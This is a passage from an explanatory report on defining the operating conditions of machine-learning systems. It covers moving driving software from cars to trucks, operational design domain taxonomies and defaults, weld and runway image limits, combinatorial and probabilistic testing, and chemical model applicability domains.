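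A test driver would report that the transfer had worked. If a technician later noticed the wrong camera height and corrected it, the truck would start braking when it was actually 60 metres from the obstacle and hit it at 61 km/h. A successful stop is therefore weak evidence that the transfer worked, unless the developer also checks that the software got the distance right.

### A vehicle that bends

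A car's back wheels follow its front wheels closely, but a trailer cuts the corner. In a steady turn, if the hitch follows a circle of radius R and the trailer's axle is a distance L behind the hitch, the axle follows a circle of radius √(R² − L²). With R = 15 metres and L = 10 metres, that radius is about 11.2 metres, so the trailer runs 3.8 metres inside the path of the hitch. If a car with 2.8 metres between its axles turns with its front axle on the same 15-metre circle, its back axle runs only about 0.3 metres inside the path of the front one.

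The trailer doesn't reach the full 3.8 metres in a short corner, but it can still cross a kerb or hit a cyclist waiting beside it. Software that plans a path only for the front of the vehicle, as if the rest will follow the same path, doesn't account for this. Kroth and colleagues note that a truck may have to use the adjacent part of the road to get round a tight corner. Drifting into the next lane would normally be a mistake for a car.

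Bridges create a similar problem. A trailer 4.4 metres high can't pass under a bridge with 4 metres of clearance, though a car can. Kroth and colleagues found that current perception datasets largely lack scenes with height restrictions such as low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches. Software built for cars could drive for years without needing to recognise a bridge as a possible obstacle.

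The trailer also blocks the view from the cab. Xie and colleagues compared how much of the area within 30 metres was hidden from different vehicles. Less than 30% was hidden from an ordinary car. They describe the hidden area for a tractor-trailer as 1.5 times greater even when it drives straight, and it rose above 70% in a 90-degree turn. In their simulated traffic, the trailer usually hid up to 10 objects from the tractor's sensors, but 20 to 30 during turns. The view is worst when the trailer is also cutting the corner. These numbers depend on the sensor layout and the simulated streets, but the geometry behind them is hard to dispute.

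Xie and colleagues also tested whether other sensors nearby could detect objects hidden from the truck. A roadside unit typically detected 40% to 60% of them, and a connected car only 20% to 40%. A truck that relied on these sensors would still miss many hidden objects, and most roads have no roadside units.

The developer could put cameras on the trailer instead. To place an object on the map, the software needs each camera's position and direction. Engineers usually measure these once, in a step called calibration, because a car's cameras barely move relative to each other. But a trailer's cameras move relative to the cab at every bend. If the trailer turns by 5 degrees, a camera 13 metres behind the hitch moves about 1.1 metres sideways. It also points 5 degrees away from its calibrated direction, which adds an error of about 2.6 metres for an object 30 metres behind the camera.

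*Mind the Hitch* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately software could locate the trailer cameras on a simulated truck with three cameras on the cab and three at the back of the trailer. With a single fixed calibration, the average error was 1.28 metres. Satellite positioning combined with motion sensors did slightly worse, at 1.38 metres. A network trained to work out the trailer's position from the camera images at each moment reduced the error to 0.45 metres.

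They also tested how much the error matters to BEVFormer, an object detector designed for rigid vehicles.

| Information about the trailer cameras | Average precision (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Trailer cameras not used | 0.049 |
| Fixed calibration | 0.058 |
| Position estimated by the new network | 0.103 |
| True position, taken from the simulator | 0.129 |

With fixed calibration, the trailer cameras added almost nothing, and the detector scored less than half of the 0.129 it reached with the true positions. Even 0.129 is very low, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the detector's rigid design and the high, tilted cameras on the cab. A test with a car on the same simulated streets would show whether they are right.

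Zhu and colleagues point out that a tractor may also pull many trailers, often from different owners. A developer who says the system supports trailer cameras therefore has to specify which trailers and camera positions it supports.

### Changing only the controller

Some researchers divide the driving software so that only one part depends on the vehicle. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with three parts. The first turns the camera image into a map of what is road and what isn't. The second uses this map to choose two points for the vehicle to drive through, 5 and 20 metres ahead. The third, a controller, turns those points into steering and throttle commands. For a new vehicle, a developer can keep the first two parts and replace or retune the controller.

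Müller and colleagues trained the second part entirely in a simulator, then put the system in a robotic truck without any further training. It drove on clear, wet and snowy roads on two continents. Unlike the perception studies by Ghilotti and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, this was a closed-loop test, in which the software's decisions affected its next input. But the truck was a fifth of full size and had no trailer, and the training included no other vehicles or pedestrians. The test is good evidence that a driving policy can still work in a different vehicle, but little evidence of how it would drive a loaded truck on a motorway.

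Xu, Tang and Tomizuka (2018) took a similar approach in simulation in *Zero-shot Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy Transfer for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner works out a path as if it were driving the original vehicle, and a controller makes the new vehicle follow that path despite differences in handling. They state that the method assumes the path suits the new vehicle and the new vehicle can follow it. They consider the method effective only when the two vehicles are similar.

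A truck can violate a car planner's assumptions about braking and vehicle shape. Stopping within 60 metres from 100 km/h requires braking at 6.4 m/s² or more, which no controller can achieve in a truck limited to 4 m/s². In a tight corner, the trailer would run over the kerb even if the tractor followed the car's path perfectly. Replacing the controller alone is not enough, because the planner needs to know the truck's braking limit and the shape of the whole vehicle.

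### One model for trucks and taxis

Waabi, a Canadian company that started with self-driving trucks and is expanding into robotaxis, presents the strongest challenge to treating trucks as a separate domain. *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber* (Kahn, 2026) reports founder Raquel Urtasun's claim that exactly the same AI models will drive both. She added that the model will know which vehicle it is driving, much as a person does.

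In principle, this answers the objection from the braking example, because the vehicle becomes the extra input that distinguishes the two domains, as the phone's location did for the bird app. But a "truck" label helps only if the model has learned how braking, turning and blind spots depend on the vehicle, which requires training examples or a good simulation.

Waabi is expanding in the opposite direction, from trucks to cars. Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* explains that the company had already taught its trucks to drive on surface streets so they could deliver directly to customers. Urtasun said this training made it possible to expand into urban taxis.

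For braking, moving software from trucks to cars is safer than the reverse. If a car follows a truck's rule and brakes fully 110 metres before an obstacle, it stops 62 metres short. This is a nuisance and may surprise the driver behind, but the car doesn't hit the obstacle. Moving from trucks to taxis isn't easier in every respect, because taxis have their own difficulties, such as stopping for passengers in busy streets. Still, success with taxis would not show that software built for cars can drive a truck.

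In June 2026, Waabi announced that it had trained its software to drive one truck, the Peterbilt 579, and then installed it in another, the Volvo VNL Autonomous, which has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics (Waabi, 2026). Waabi called the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that it used no new data from the road or from simulation and no fine-tuning. According to the company, the Volvo drove on highways and complex city streets without human intervention from the first mile.

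If the claim holds up, it is impressive, and it would mean that a new vehicle doesn't automatically require a new model. Waabi changed the whole set of sensors at once, whereas small changes in camera position were enough to make several of the robot-arm models that Fei and colleagues tested fail.

However, both vehicles are heavy trucks that pull trailers. They share the long stopping distances, hitch and blind spots that distinguish a truck from a car, so Waabi did not test the hardest differences. Waabi also gave no mileage or failure rate, so "without human intervention" could describe a short demonstration or months of driving.

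Independent evidence is also scarce. The announcement includes praise from Volvo's autonomous driving division, but Trucking Dive reports that Volvo Group's venture capital arm is an investor in Waabi. Kahn reported in January 2026 that the Volvo trucks running Waabi's software in Texas still had safety drivers because Waabi was waiting for full validation of the Volvo platform. By June, Volvo planned to begin fully driverless operation on US highways in early 2027, according to Trucking Dive.

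A developer who has only a car system therefore can't use Waabi's result to claim that the system supports trucks, and a truck version would need its own tests. The table lists the car software's assumptions and whether each holds in a loaded tractor-trailer. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here tests the assumption separately.

| Assumption in the car system | In a truck | Reason |
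|---|---|---|
| Lane markings and traffic lights have the same meaning | Kept | The truck uses the same roads |
| Full braking gives about 8 m/s² | Broken | A loaded truck may manage only about 4 m/s² |
| The vehicle's weight changes little between trips | Broken | The trailer can be full, empty or absent |
| A hard swerve is a safe way to avoid an obstacle | Broken | A high load can tip over before the tyres slide |
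| Seeing 100 metres ahead is enough | Broken at highway speed | A loaded truck may need more than 150 metres to stop |
| The back of the vehicle follows the front | Broken | The trailer cuts corners by up to several metres |
| If the road is clear, the vehicle fits under the bridge | Broken | A trailer can be more than 4 metres high |
| The vehicle hides little of its own surroundings | Broken | More than 70% of the nearby area was hidden in a simulated 90-degree turn |
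| Cameras stay in place relative to each other | Kept on the cab, broken on the trailer | The trailer moves at the hitch |
| Objects look similar enough from the height of a cab | Untested | Researchers expect a loss but haven't measured the effect of height alone |
| A new controller can follow the old planner's path | Broken for hard braking, otherwise untested at full size | The closed-loop test used a small truck without a trailer |
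| A model that knows its vehicle can switch from car to truck | Untested | Waabi's published transfer was between two trucks |

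## How are supported operating conditions written so that they can be checked?

The developer of the car software can exclude trucks in one line, but describing the conditions in which the software works takes longer. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "for highway use in good weather" covers a motorway exit in drizzle. To settle such cases in advance, the developer splits the description into attributes, gives each one a unit and a range, names the exclusions, and sets a default for anything not listed.

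The table does this for the car software, with invented numbers.

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Passenger car, loaded weight up to 3,500 kg | Any trailer |
| Road | Motorway with a barrier between directions | Exits, toll stations, roadworks |
| Speed | 0 to 120 km/h | Above 120 km/h |
| Rainfall | Up to 2.5 mm per hour, averaged over 10 minutes | Heavier rain, any snow or hail |
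| Visibility | 300 m or more | Less than 300 m |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Ice, snow, standing water |
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Night |
| Anything not listed | | Always outside |

"Good weather" alone takes up three rows. The rainfall limit also needs an averaging period. If the developer averaged over an hour, ten minutes of rain at 15 mm per hour in an otherwise dry hour would count as 2.5 mm per hour and fall within the range.

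*Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a draft from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, compares rainfall and visibility as ways of describing the same weather. Physical measures such as rainfall relate more directly to what happens to the vehicle, but weather records and forecasts often aren't detailed enough to provide them, and laypeople find them hard to interpret. Visibility is easier to understand, but the same fog can affect a camera and a radar differently, so a developer who specifies a visibility of, say, 300 metres also has to specify which sensor that figure applies to.

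A precise limit can still be useless if no one can tell in advance whether conditions will stay within it. Connected Places Catapult wants an operational design domain (ODD) to contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. Daylight meets this requirement, but "multi-lane highways, but no overtaking by other vehicles" does not, because another driver could overtake at any moment. An ODD that excludes cyclists may be acceptable if the vehicle stays on roads with restricted access.

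A map of permitted roads is a simple alternative, and the developer can inspect each road on it. But a map doesn't cover the weather and can't easily show a rule like "no rural roads at night". Roads also change, so the specification has to define which changes are acceptable.

### Shared lists of attributes

Regulators and buyers couldn't compare operating conditions if every developer described them with its own attributes. BSI, the British standards body, published a taxonomy of driving conditions in 2020 as PAS 1883. Its content was used in an international standard, ISO 34503, so BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) now gives guidance on applying the international taxonomy instead of repeating the original.

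The standard from ISO (2023) sorts conditions into three branches. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as the type of road, its lanes, signs, surface and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An annex covers conditions inside the vehicle, which it calls "operational design conditions". A developer of truck software might be unsure where to list the trailer's weight, but listing it under the wrong heading is better than leaving it out.

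These taxonomies are hierarchical, which keeps specifications short, but a single term can cover more than the developer meant. In an example from Connected Places Catapult, "Arterial (all)" stands for seven kinds of road, including urban motorways, rural motorways and high streets with a lot of through traffic. A developer who uses the term with only motorways in mind also claims that the system can handle those high streets.

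*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to the common phrase "ODD taxonomy", arguing that the lists it refers to describe attributes of the world, while an ODD is a property of one particular system and changes whenever its sensors or design change. A motorway has the same attributes for a car and a truck, so a developer who moves the software from a car to a truck can keep the list but has to set the ranges again.

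ISO has two separate terms for conditions outside the system. The target operational domain covers the conditions where someone wants to use the system, and the current operational domain covers the conditions around the vehicle right now. If a city wants a shuttle service all year and the shuttle's ODD excludes snow, the city can compare the target domain with the ODD and see that it needs another plan for snowy days. ISO also requires an ODD to be testable and calls for test scenarios inside it, outside it and at its boundary.

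A computer can make these comparisons only if it can read the specification. ASAM (2025), an association that sets standards for automotive development and testing, released version 1.0.0 of the OpenODD format in April 2025. It consists of a data model with rules for including or excluding conditions. Developers can write the rules in a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and convert between the two. A test engineer could then search a library of driving scenarios for those that fall inside the ODD.

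Germany's rail industry has a specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, from May 2025. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that it extends the automotive idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to any AI system in rail, lists ten purposes for an ODD and sets out the steps of its life cycle. One purpose is to work out which sensors or data a system needs to detect that it has left its ODD. The researchers, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, think all AI applications would benefit from this approach. They add that if the input drifts and the developer has to retrain the model, the ODD needs revising too, which is slow and expensive.

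### What happens to conditions nobody listed

The last row of the highway table excludes every condition that the developer hasn't permitted. Connected Places Catapult calls this a restrictive definition. A permissive definition allows everything that the developer hasn't excluded. The names are easy to mix up, and one paragraph of the draft swaps them by describing "Motorways only" as permissive, so a developer would do better to write the default out as a sentence.

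| Is the condition on the developer's list? | Excluded unless permitted (restrictive) | Permitted unless excluded (permissive) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Inside | Outside |
| No, but it is in the taxonomy | Outside | Inside |
| No, and it isn't in the taxonomy either | Outside | Undefined |

Suppose the taxonomy contains tunnels but has no entry for delivery robots. If the developer mentions neither, a restrictive definition excludes both. A permissive definition includes tunnels, perhaps only because the developer forgot to exclude them, and leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may drive on a road with delivery robots. The restrictive default also fits SAE International's definition better, because a developer can't have "specifically designed" a system for conditions they never considered.

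The permissive default is more convenient for a taxi that can use nearly every road in a city, because "all roads except dirt tracks" is much shorter than a list of everything allowed. The restrictive default, taken literally, would also mean that the taxi is never inside its ODD, because every real street contains something that no taxonomy lists, such as an inflatable Santa in a front garden. In practice, the default has to apply to the kinds of condition in the taxonomy, and someone has to judge separately which unlisted things matter.

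Most specifications will mix inclusions and exclusions, as in "rural roads except motorways". Connected Places Catapult suggests adding an "other" entry at each level of the taxonomy so that a developer can, for example, exclude unusual junctions without naming them all.

The choice of default also matters when a taxonomy changes. Suppose a taxonomy has 26 features, A to Z. A developer who permits C to Y and a developer who forbids A, B and Z have described the same ODD. If the next edition adds a 27th feature and neither developer revises their description, the first ODD will exclude the new feature and the second will include it.

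Both outcomes can be dangerous. The permissive ODD now allows the vehicle into conditions it was not designed for. With the restrictive ODD, a search for relevant tests will skip every scenario that contains the new feature, even if the vehicle will meet that feature on the road. Connected Places Catapult concludes that neither default prevents such errors and that each specification should name the edition of the taxonomy it uses.

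For a document that users read, the restrictive default still seems better. If the developer forgets to list a condition, the user loses a feature that might have worked, but under the permissive default the developer would unintentionally promise to support that condition.

### Checking a photograph of a weld

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example of an operational design domain (ODD) outside driving. The carmaker Renault has people inspect the welds on car bodies, and it wants software that can approve the good ones from photographs so that the inspectors have fewer to check. Domain experts set limits on image brightness, on rotation (between −30° and +30°) and on how far the part may shift in the picture (up to 5 mm).

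The railway paper gives the rotation limit as 30° and cites the web pages of a public competition to build the software. But *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, by Confiance AI, the French research programme behind the competition, gives the limit as 10° in either direction. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, a later description of the same task, also gives 10°. A weld rotated by 20° is therefore supported according to the railway paper but not according to the organisers.

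For an image outside the ODD, the software has to output "unknown" and send the image to an inspector. If the true limit is 10° and someone programs 30°, the software will classify welds that it should have sent to an inspector. In the later dataset of about 114,000 images, 1.4% of welds are defective. At that rate, 1,000 welds rotated between 10° and 30° would include about 14 defective ones, and nobody would have claimed that the software can detect them. Programming 10° when the true limit is 30° would only create extra work for the inspectors.

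The other limits are hard to check as well.

| Attribute | Limit given by the organisers | What a person checking it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" | A unit that applies to images |
| Blur | "Can be variable" | A limit |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | The direction that counts as 0° |
| Position | Shift of 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | The scale for each camera |

Lumens measure a lamp's light output and the position limit is in millimetres, but the software receives only pixel values. The organisers note that the conversion from millimetres to pixels depends on the weld and the camera. If a camera is close enough to double the size of everything in the image, 5 mm becomes 200 pixels instead of 100, and software with a fixed limit of 100 pixels would reject parts that had moved by only 3 mm.

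When competitors asked about blur, Confiance AI's *FAQ* answered that an image is outside the operational design domain (ODD) when a person can no longer see the state of the weld. The same rule applies to brightness, so an image with a brightness of 58 and a perfectly visible weld is inside the ODD under this rule, even though its brightness is outside the numeric limits. The organisers had to call one competitor's dark image ambiguous, though probably just outside the ODD.

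They also chose images that were clearly inside or outside the ODD to test whether software recognises its limits. This makes the scoring fair but gives little evidence of how the software handles borderline images, which ISO would want in the test.

The list also omits weld type. The competition used three types and the later dataset has twelve, so a model trained on the first three could receive a photograph that meets every stated condition but shows a type it wasn't trained on.

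*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) puts inadequate specification of the ODD first in its list of root causes of AI risk. It classifies this cause as procedural, meaning it comes from how people work and is hard to measure. This fits the weld example, where someone had to compare the documents to find the disagreement between 10° and 30° because no accuracy score would have revealed it.

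### From the aircraft to the image

The weld specification describes the image directly. For a larger machine, engineers usually know the operating conditions of the whole system, but the model inside it receives only images. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies the term ODD to the learned component. Its definition, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), covers the conditions under which "a given AI/ML constituent" is designed to function as intended. Engineers therefore have to work out what the aircraft's operating conditions mean for that component.

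Dario and colleagues describe work by Cappi and colleagues on a model that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. Cappi's team translated the landing system's operational design domain (ODD) into requirements on the image. Some of these come from geometry, because the aircraft's position determines where the runway appears. Others concern features people look for when identifying a runway. The researchers then checked whether a public dataset of landing images was relevant to the ODD and representative of it.

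In a simplified calculation, an object of width W at distance d appears about f × W ÷ d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 2,000 and the runway is 45 metres wide. If the landing system has to work between 6 km and 1 km from the runway, the model has to recognise runways between 15 and 90 pixels wide.

The angle of approach can also be checked from the image. If an aircraft is descending towards a point on the runway at an angle θ, that point appears in the image about f × tan θ pixels below the horizon, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an allowed range of 2.5° to 3.5° becomes 87 to 122 pixels. If the point is 200 pixels below the horizon, the angle is about 5.7°, which is far too steep.

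The calculation also works in reverse. If tests show that the model needs the runway to appear at least 20 pixels wide, the system can support a 45-metre runway only within 4.5 km, and a 30-metre runway only within 3 km. The original specification had no limit on runway width, and the need for one might have gone unnoticed without the translation.

Fog is harder to express as an image limit because its effect on the image depends on the runway lights, the colour of the ground and the camera's exposure. A visibility of 2 km therefore doesn't correspond to one level of contrast. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that system limits and image limits don't always match. It makes sense to state both, so that flight data can show whether the aircraft is where it should be and software can check whether the model supports the image.

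### Conditions that are safe only one at a time

In the highway table, wet roads and the hour before sunset are both inside the ODD. A car driving west after a shower can face both at once, and glare from the wet surface can hide the lane markings. Because the table lists each range separately, the combination looks supported even if the developer tested each condition many times but never the two together.

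Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten attributes with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one test per minute, day and night, running each once would take almost two years.

Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. The tester chooses tests so that every level of each attribute occurs at least once with every level of every other attribute. Ten attributes with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen.

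With three attributes that have two levels each, four tests are enough.

| Test | Sun | Road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Wet | Light |
| 2 | Low | Dry | Heavy |
| 3 | High | Wet | Heavy |
| 4 | High | Dry | Light |

The four tests cover every pair, including low sun with a wet road, but none combines low sun, a wet road and heavy traffic. If the software handles glare from low sun on a wet road by following the car in front, and fails when there are several cars, these pairwise tests will miss the problem. A developer can instead cover every group of three, which takes at least 64 tests for ten attributes with four levels each.

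Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects instead that combinatorial methods reduce the number of tests by ignoring how often each condition occurs. The share of tests a model passes therefore doesn't predict how often it will be right in use. In his example, a model recognises cats better than dogs, so a test in Germany should use the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs. The bird app had the same problem with garden birds and waders.

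Wiesbrock, of the German company ITPower Solutions, proposes adding probabilities to the ODD. The tester divides the possible conditions into classes, states how often each condition occurs on its own, and describes how some depend on others, as temperature depends on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and the tester draws test cases according to these probabilities. For example, if 3/7 of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, 1/7 of the test pictures should show black dogs. In a combinatorial test with two colours for each animal, about a quarter of the pictures would show black dogs.

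Dependencies between conditions matter because their separate frequencies don't determine how often they coincide. Suppose the sun is low during 10% of driving time and the road is wet during 20%. If the two are independent, they coincide 2% of the time. Without that assumption, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% (the road is never wet when the sun is low) to 10% (it always is). If the software fails in 10% of cases with both conditions and in 0.1% of all others, its overall failure rate is about 0.3% under independence, but could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 1.1%.

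A developer who guesses the dependencies can therefore get a precise answer that is wrong. Wiesbrock reports that even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial selection in his own experiments, one of which he calls simple. He wants testers to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be uniform within each, but admits they can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

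Developers of a driving system would probably want both methods, because they serve different purposes. A probabilistic ODD helps estimate how often a system fails overall, but it is a slow way to find rare problems. A combination that occurs 0.5% of the time will appear only about five times in 1,000 random tests. Pairwise testing guarantees that such a combination appears at least once, which may be enough to reveal a gross failure.

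If a combination of conditions turns out to be a problem, the specification needs a conditional rule, such as "no wet roads when the sun is less than 10° above the horizon". Connected Places Catapult accepts that real systems need such rules, although each one makes the operational design domain (ODD) harder for a regulator or safety driver to understand.

Conditional rules can also cause test-selection software to leave out scenarios it should keep. Suppose a vehicle cannot turn right at roundabouts. A simple search removes every scenario that has both a right turn and a roundabout, including one where the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later turns left at a roundabout. The vehicle supports that drive, and the developer should test it.

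### When the conditions resist description

All of this assumes people can describe the conditions that matter. Dario and colleagues note that engineers mostly use machine learning because they can't fully specify the operational domain, so they have the system learn from examples. If Renault could write down exactly what a bad weld looks like in every photograph, it might not need a learned model. A precise ODD for such a system seems to require the same description that engineers couldn't write, which is why they chose machine learning.

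But the conditions for a task can be much easier to specify than the task itself. Renault can limit how far the part may be rotated without defining a bad weld in terms of pixels. Dario and colleagues themselves say that engineers can still specify the position, speed and weather for a whole system. The objection is stronger for the content of an image, because a photograph with a strip of tape across the weld would still meet limits on brightness and rotation.

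In the concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM asks only that an operational design domain (ODD) be complete relative to a chosen taxonomy, because no taxonomy can list everything in the world. Every attribute in the taxonomy must be marked as inside or outside the ODD, which a reviewer can check. The check doesn't cover tape on a weld if the taxonomy has no entry for foreign objects.

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying too heavily on human categories gives developers false confidence. People describe a domain in terms of rain, road layouts and pedestrians, but a model receives arrays of numbers, and the boundary where it starts to fail may not follow any of these categories. Fog, for example, is hard for people but may be easy for a given model. Their examples include a standard image-recognition model that labelled street art on a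 building as a bus.

They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The automated system kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path. An ODD that listed pedestrians and cyclists as supported would have looked complete to most reviewers, but she didn't fit neatly into either category.

Ryan and McDermid would still start with a human-written domain and use it to design the model. They would then probe the model to find where it actually works, and use the gaps to decide which other safeguards the system needs. They think more training is worthwhile only when a gap is dangerous and nothing else can deal with it, because they expect extra data to "plug a few more holes" at best.

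The robot-arm experiments by Fei and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic in some cases and about right in others. Training on varied scenes helped far more with a moved camera than with a new starting position. Both changes are easy to describe, but a person couldn't have predicted from the descriptions alone which one the training would help with more.

Someone has to translate what probing finds into terms that a driver or a sensor can use. If a model fails on a certain pattern of pixel values, a driver can't check for that pattern by looking out of the window. The boundary may also move each time the developer retrains the model. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is.

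For now, the operating domain still has to be defined in human terms, because drivers, buyers and regulators can't apply any other kind of definition. But this definition only describes where the developer intends the system to work. Before claiming that the system does work there, the developer has to test it throughout the domain, including in conditions that seem easy to a person.

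## How can a developer describe the input a model cannot handle?

Limits on brightness and rotation don't exclude an image of a weld with tape across it, so the developer also has to describe other input the model can't handle. Some limits are easy to write down, but the developer has to compute others from the training data because nobody can put them into words.

### Five kinds of unsupported input

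The table sorts the input that the bird app might not support, with a way to document each kind.

| Kind | Example | How to document it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | A video file | Schema |
| Corrupted | A photograph with raindrops on the lens | Tolerance test |
| Outside the task | A photograph of a cat | Default rule, with a few named exclusions |
| Close to the task but different | An American robin | Named exclusion |
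| Valid but rare in training | A species with only 12 training photographs | Counts for each subgroup |

A schema lists a system's input fields and gives each one a type, a unit and a permitted range. The app's schema might require a JPEG file with three colour channels and at least 600 pixels on each side. Software can check these requirements before the model runs, so malformed input is the easiest kind to exclude.

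A schema that checks only whether a value is in range can miss values in the wrong units. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If the schema permits −40 to 50 degrees, a reading of 68°F (20°C) fails the check, but 41°F (5°C) passes and the system treats a cold day as a hot one.

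Corruption is a matter of degree. Most photographs are slightly blurred, so a ban on blur would exclude nearly all of them. In a tolerance test, the developer adds increasing amounts of one kind of damage to ordinary test images and records how quickly the errors rise. Dario and colleagues damaged 2,212 synthetic runway images in 15 ways to evaluate monitors, but their results also work as a tolerance test. The table gives the share of images in which the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The share was 20.2% for undamaged images.

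| Damage | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

A developer who accepted errors in 30% of images (far too many for a real landing) could support all three levels of fog, no level of noise, and only the small level of everything else. The developer would still need to translate "small" into something a pilot can measure, such as visibility in metres.

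A default rule is enough for cats and receipts, while close neighbours such as the American robin need naming.

Input that is valid but rare in training is harder to spot, because it belongs to the task and nothing is wrong with the file. The developer can publish how many training and test photographs each species has, but counts by species can hide gaps. An app might have 8,000 photographs of mute swans but only 30 of their young, which would show up only in a count by age.

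The developer also needs to know how often each kind of input occurs in use. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats this as a key part of defining an operational design domain (ODD). Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs at airports. The safety analysis allows 4 failures in 10,000 flights, or 2 in 10,000 signs, assuming an aircraft meets two such signs per flight. At airports with eight signs per flight, the same reasoning would allow only 0.5 failures in 10,000 signs. A detector that is reliable enough for one airport could therefore be too unreliable for another with the same kind of sign.

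### The applicability domain of a chemical model

Chemical regulators have dealt with computed limits for more than twenty years. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from numbers, called descriptors, that describe the molecule. *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists what regulators need to know about such a model. The third item is "a defined domain of applicability", and the checklist for assessing models in OECD (2023) still includes it.

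OECD (2007) guidance defines a model's applicability domain as the chemical structures and responses for which the model predicts "with a given reliability". Its simplest example is a model that predicts an alcohol's narcotic effect from its molecular weight, trained on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is inside the domain because its weight falls between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol and octanol are outside because methanol is lighter than every training chemical and octanol is heavier.

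This caution has a chemical reason. In a related family, the aldehydes, the relationship that predicts toxicity no longer holds for molecules with more than ten carbon atoms, because they act in a different way.

With several descriptors, a common measure of how unusual a chemical is compared with the training set is its leverage:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row for each training chemical and one column for each parameter (the descriptors plus a constant), and x holds the same parameters for the new chemical. With a single descriptor z, leverage is 1/n + (z − z̄)² ÷ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)², where z̄ is the training average. It is lowest for an average chemical and grows with the square of the distance from the average. With several descriptors, leverage also depends on how they vary together, so a chemical with an unusual combination of ordinary values can have high leverage.

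The average leverage of the training chemicals is p/n, where p is the number of model parameters and n is the number of training chemicals. The usual warning value is three times that average, h* = 3p/n. For a model with 5 parameters and 200 training chemicals, the warning value is 3 × 5 ÷ 200 = 0.075, so a chemical with a leverage of 0.09 would get a warning.

*Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway* writes the rule as 3(p + 1)/n because it leaves the constant out of p. Using one version of the formula with the other version's definition of p gives 0.06 or 0.09 instead of 0.075, so the developer should publish the number as well as the formula.

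In a real example from the OECD guidance, a model trained on 86 chemicals uses one descriptor to predict toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small fish. The model's warning value is 0.07. Six of the training chemicals and two of the eight test chemicals exceed it.

The rule works poorly with very little data. The alcohol model has 2 parameters and 5 chemicals, which gives a warning value of 1.2. Octanol's leverage is about 0.95 and methanol's is about 0.87, so neither triggers a warning, although the simple range check excludes both. A training chemical's leverage can't exceed 1, so no training chemical could trigger this warning.

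*In silico insights into the design of novel NR2B-selective NMDA receptor antagonists* describes a model with 6 parameters and 26 training compounds, which gives a warning value of 0.69. Every compound was below that value, and the paper concludes that the predicted activities are reliable. The OECD guidance doesn't support that conclusion, because a chemical can have ordinary descriptors and still act in a way the model doesn't cover. For instance, many simple esters are mildly narcotic to aquatic life, but a halogen atom in one particular position makes an ester react with large molecules in the organism, which drastically raises its toxicity.

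Chemists therefore combine several checks. Some programs split a molecule into fragments and warn if any fragment is missing from the training set. The OECD describes a procedure that checks, in order, the descriptor ranges, the similarity to chemicals the model predicted correctly, the reactive groups, and whether the body is likely to convert the chemical into something else. Predictions that pass all four checks are more reliable, but fewer chemicals pass. The OECD treats this as a trade-off, with no absolute boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions.

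### Boundaries that follow the data

Suppose the developer of the car software has recordings only from cold nights and warm days. If the developer defines the domain by separate ranges for temperature and light, it includes a warm night, although nobody recorded one. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. It would exclude the warm night but include a mild evening halfway between the two groups. A density method, which estimates how much training data lies near each point, would exclude both.

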